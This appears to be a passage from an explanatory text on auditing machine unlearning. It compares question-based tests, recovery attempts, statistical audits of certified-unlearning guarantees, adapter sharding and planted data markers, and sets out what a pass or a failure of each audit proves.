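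Bilingual reviewers checked 400 translated examples in each language and approved at least 93%, so bad translations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. A model that fails the forget-quality test differs from the reference but does not necessarily still hold the facts, since damage to its Hindi could also cause a difference. The main results come from invented facts and a single unlearning method, which Lizzo and Heck developed themselves.

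Lizzo and Heck distinguish behavioural forgetting, where a model passes a particular set of questions, from information inaccessibility, where nobody can recover the information by a specified range of methods. They recommend testing with the original questions, then with the same questions in other wordings, languages or media, and finally with deliberate attempts to recover the information. Even if those attempts fail, they don't prove that the information is gone, because an untried method might still work.

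### Auditing the algorithm instead of the answers

A statistical audit asks whether an unlearning algorithm leaves detectable traces of the data it was supposed to remove. It tests a formal guarantee called certified unlearning. In its simplest form, the guarantee says that for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_r \in S] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[M_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_u \in S],$$

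where $M_u$ is the unlearned model and $M_r$ is a reference model produced without the forget data. If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the two have the same distribution, which is exact unlearning. If it is 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 11% more likely under one than under the other.

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, estimate how large $\varepsilon$ must be at least:

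1. Divide a pool of data into small batches and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain data and the chosen half, then unlearn that half.
3. Look only at the unlearned model and guess which batches were in the training data. The auditor may skip uncertain ones.
4. Repeat with new random choices and compare the number of correct guesses with chance.

Suppose the pool has only two batches, and a coin toss decides which one the model trains on and then unlearns. The other is never used. If the guarantee holds, the auditor can guess which batch was used with probability at most $e^{2\varepsilon}/(1+e^{2\varepsilon})$. The exponent is $2\varepsilon$ because each of the two possible unlearned models may differ from the reference by $\varepsilon$. If the auditor is right 90% of the time over many runs, then, leaving sampling error aside, $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\frac{1}{2}\ln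 9$, or about 1.1, so an algorithm that claims $\varepsilon = 0.1$ does not meet its guarantee.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues ran the audit on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, and on text by Shakespeare. For algorithms with a mathematical guarantee, the lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ were very small, consistent with their claims. For algorithms without one, including gradient ascent on the forget set and further training on the retain set, the bounds were often above 50 or 60. At $\varepsilon = 50$, the permitted ratio is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is too large to be a meaningful guarantee. Gradient ascent is also commonly used for unlearning in language models, so the result is a reason to be suspicious of it there too, though the bounds may differ in size.

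A low bound cannot prove that unlearning worked, because a better auditor might guess more accurately. The method also requires many rounds of training and unlearning, and access to the starting model and the order of the training data. A developer could do this for a small fine-tuned model but not for a large model trained from scratch. Because the audit measures the influence of data, it doesn't show whether a model retains a fact it learned from another source.

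### Building evidence of deletion into the model

Developers can also prepare for deletion before training. Jia and colleagues describe a system by Chowdhury and colleagues that divides the fine-tuning data into shards and trains a separate small module, called an adapter, on each shard. To unlearn some data, the developer removes the adapters trained on it. An auditor with access to the training records could then check which adapters the data had affected and whether the developer is still using them. This check is much more direct than asking the model questions, but removing adapters cannot remove anything the base model learned before fine-tuning.

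In another approach, the data's owner plants a marker in it before training, such as an unusual response to a secret phrase. If the model still gives that response after the supposed deletion, the data still influences it, but if the response is gone, the developer may have removed the data or only the marker. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite research showing that a dishonest provider can cheat such a check.

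| Audit | Access it needs | What a failure proves | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in varied wordings, formats and languages | The model's answers, and a reference model to allow for guessing | The model still reveals the fact more often than the reference | These questions did not reveal it |
| Recovery through prompts, further training or hidden states | Usually the model's parameters or internal values, plus a control model | The model still holds the fact, if the control does not show the same gain | This attempt at recovery failed |
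| Statistical audit of the algorithm | Repeated training and unlearning, the starting model and the data order | The algorithm's true $\varepsilon$ is above the bound, at the stated confidence level | The audit found no evidence against the guarantee |
| Separate adapters | Complete training records and the model's components | The developer is still using a component trained on the forget data | The forget data no longer affects the model, if the records are accurate and the base model never saw it |
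| Planted markers | Control of the data before training, and the model's answers | The marked data still influences the model | The marker no longer works |
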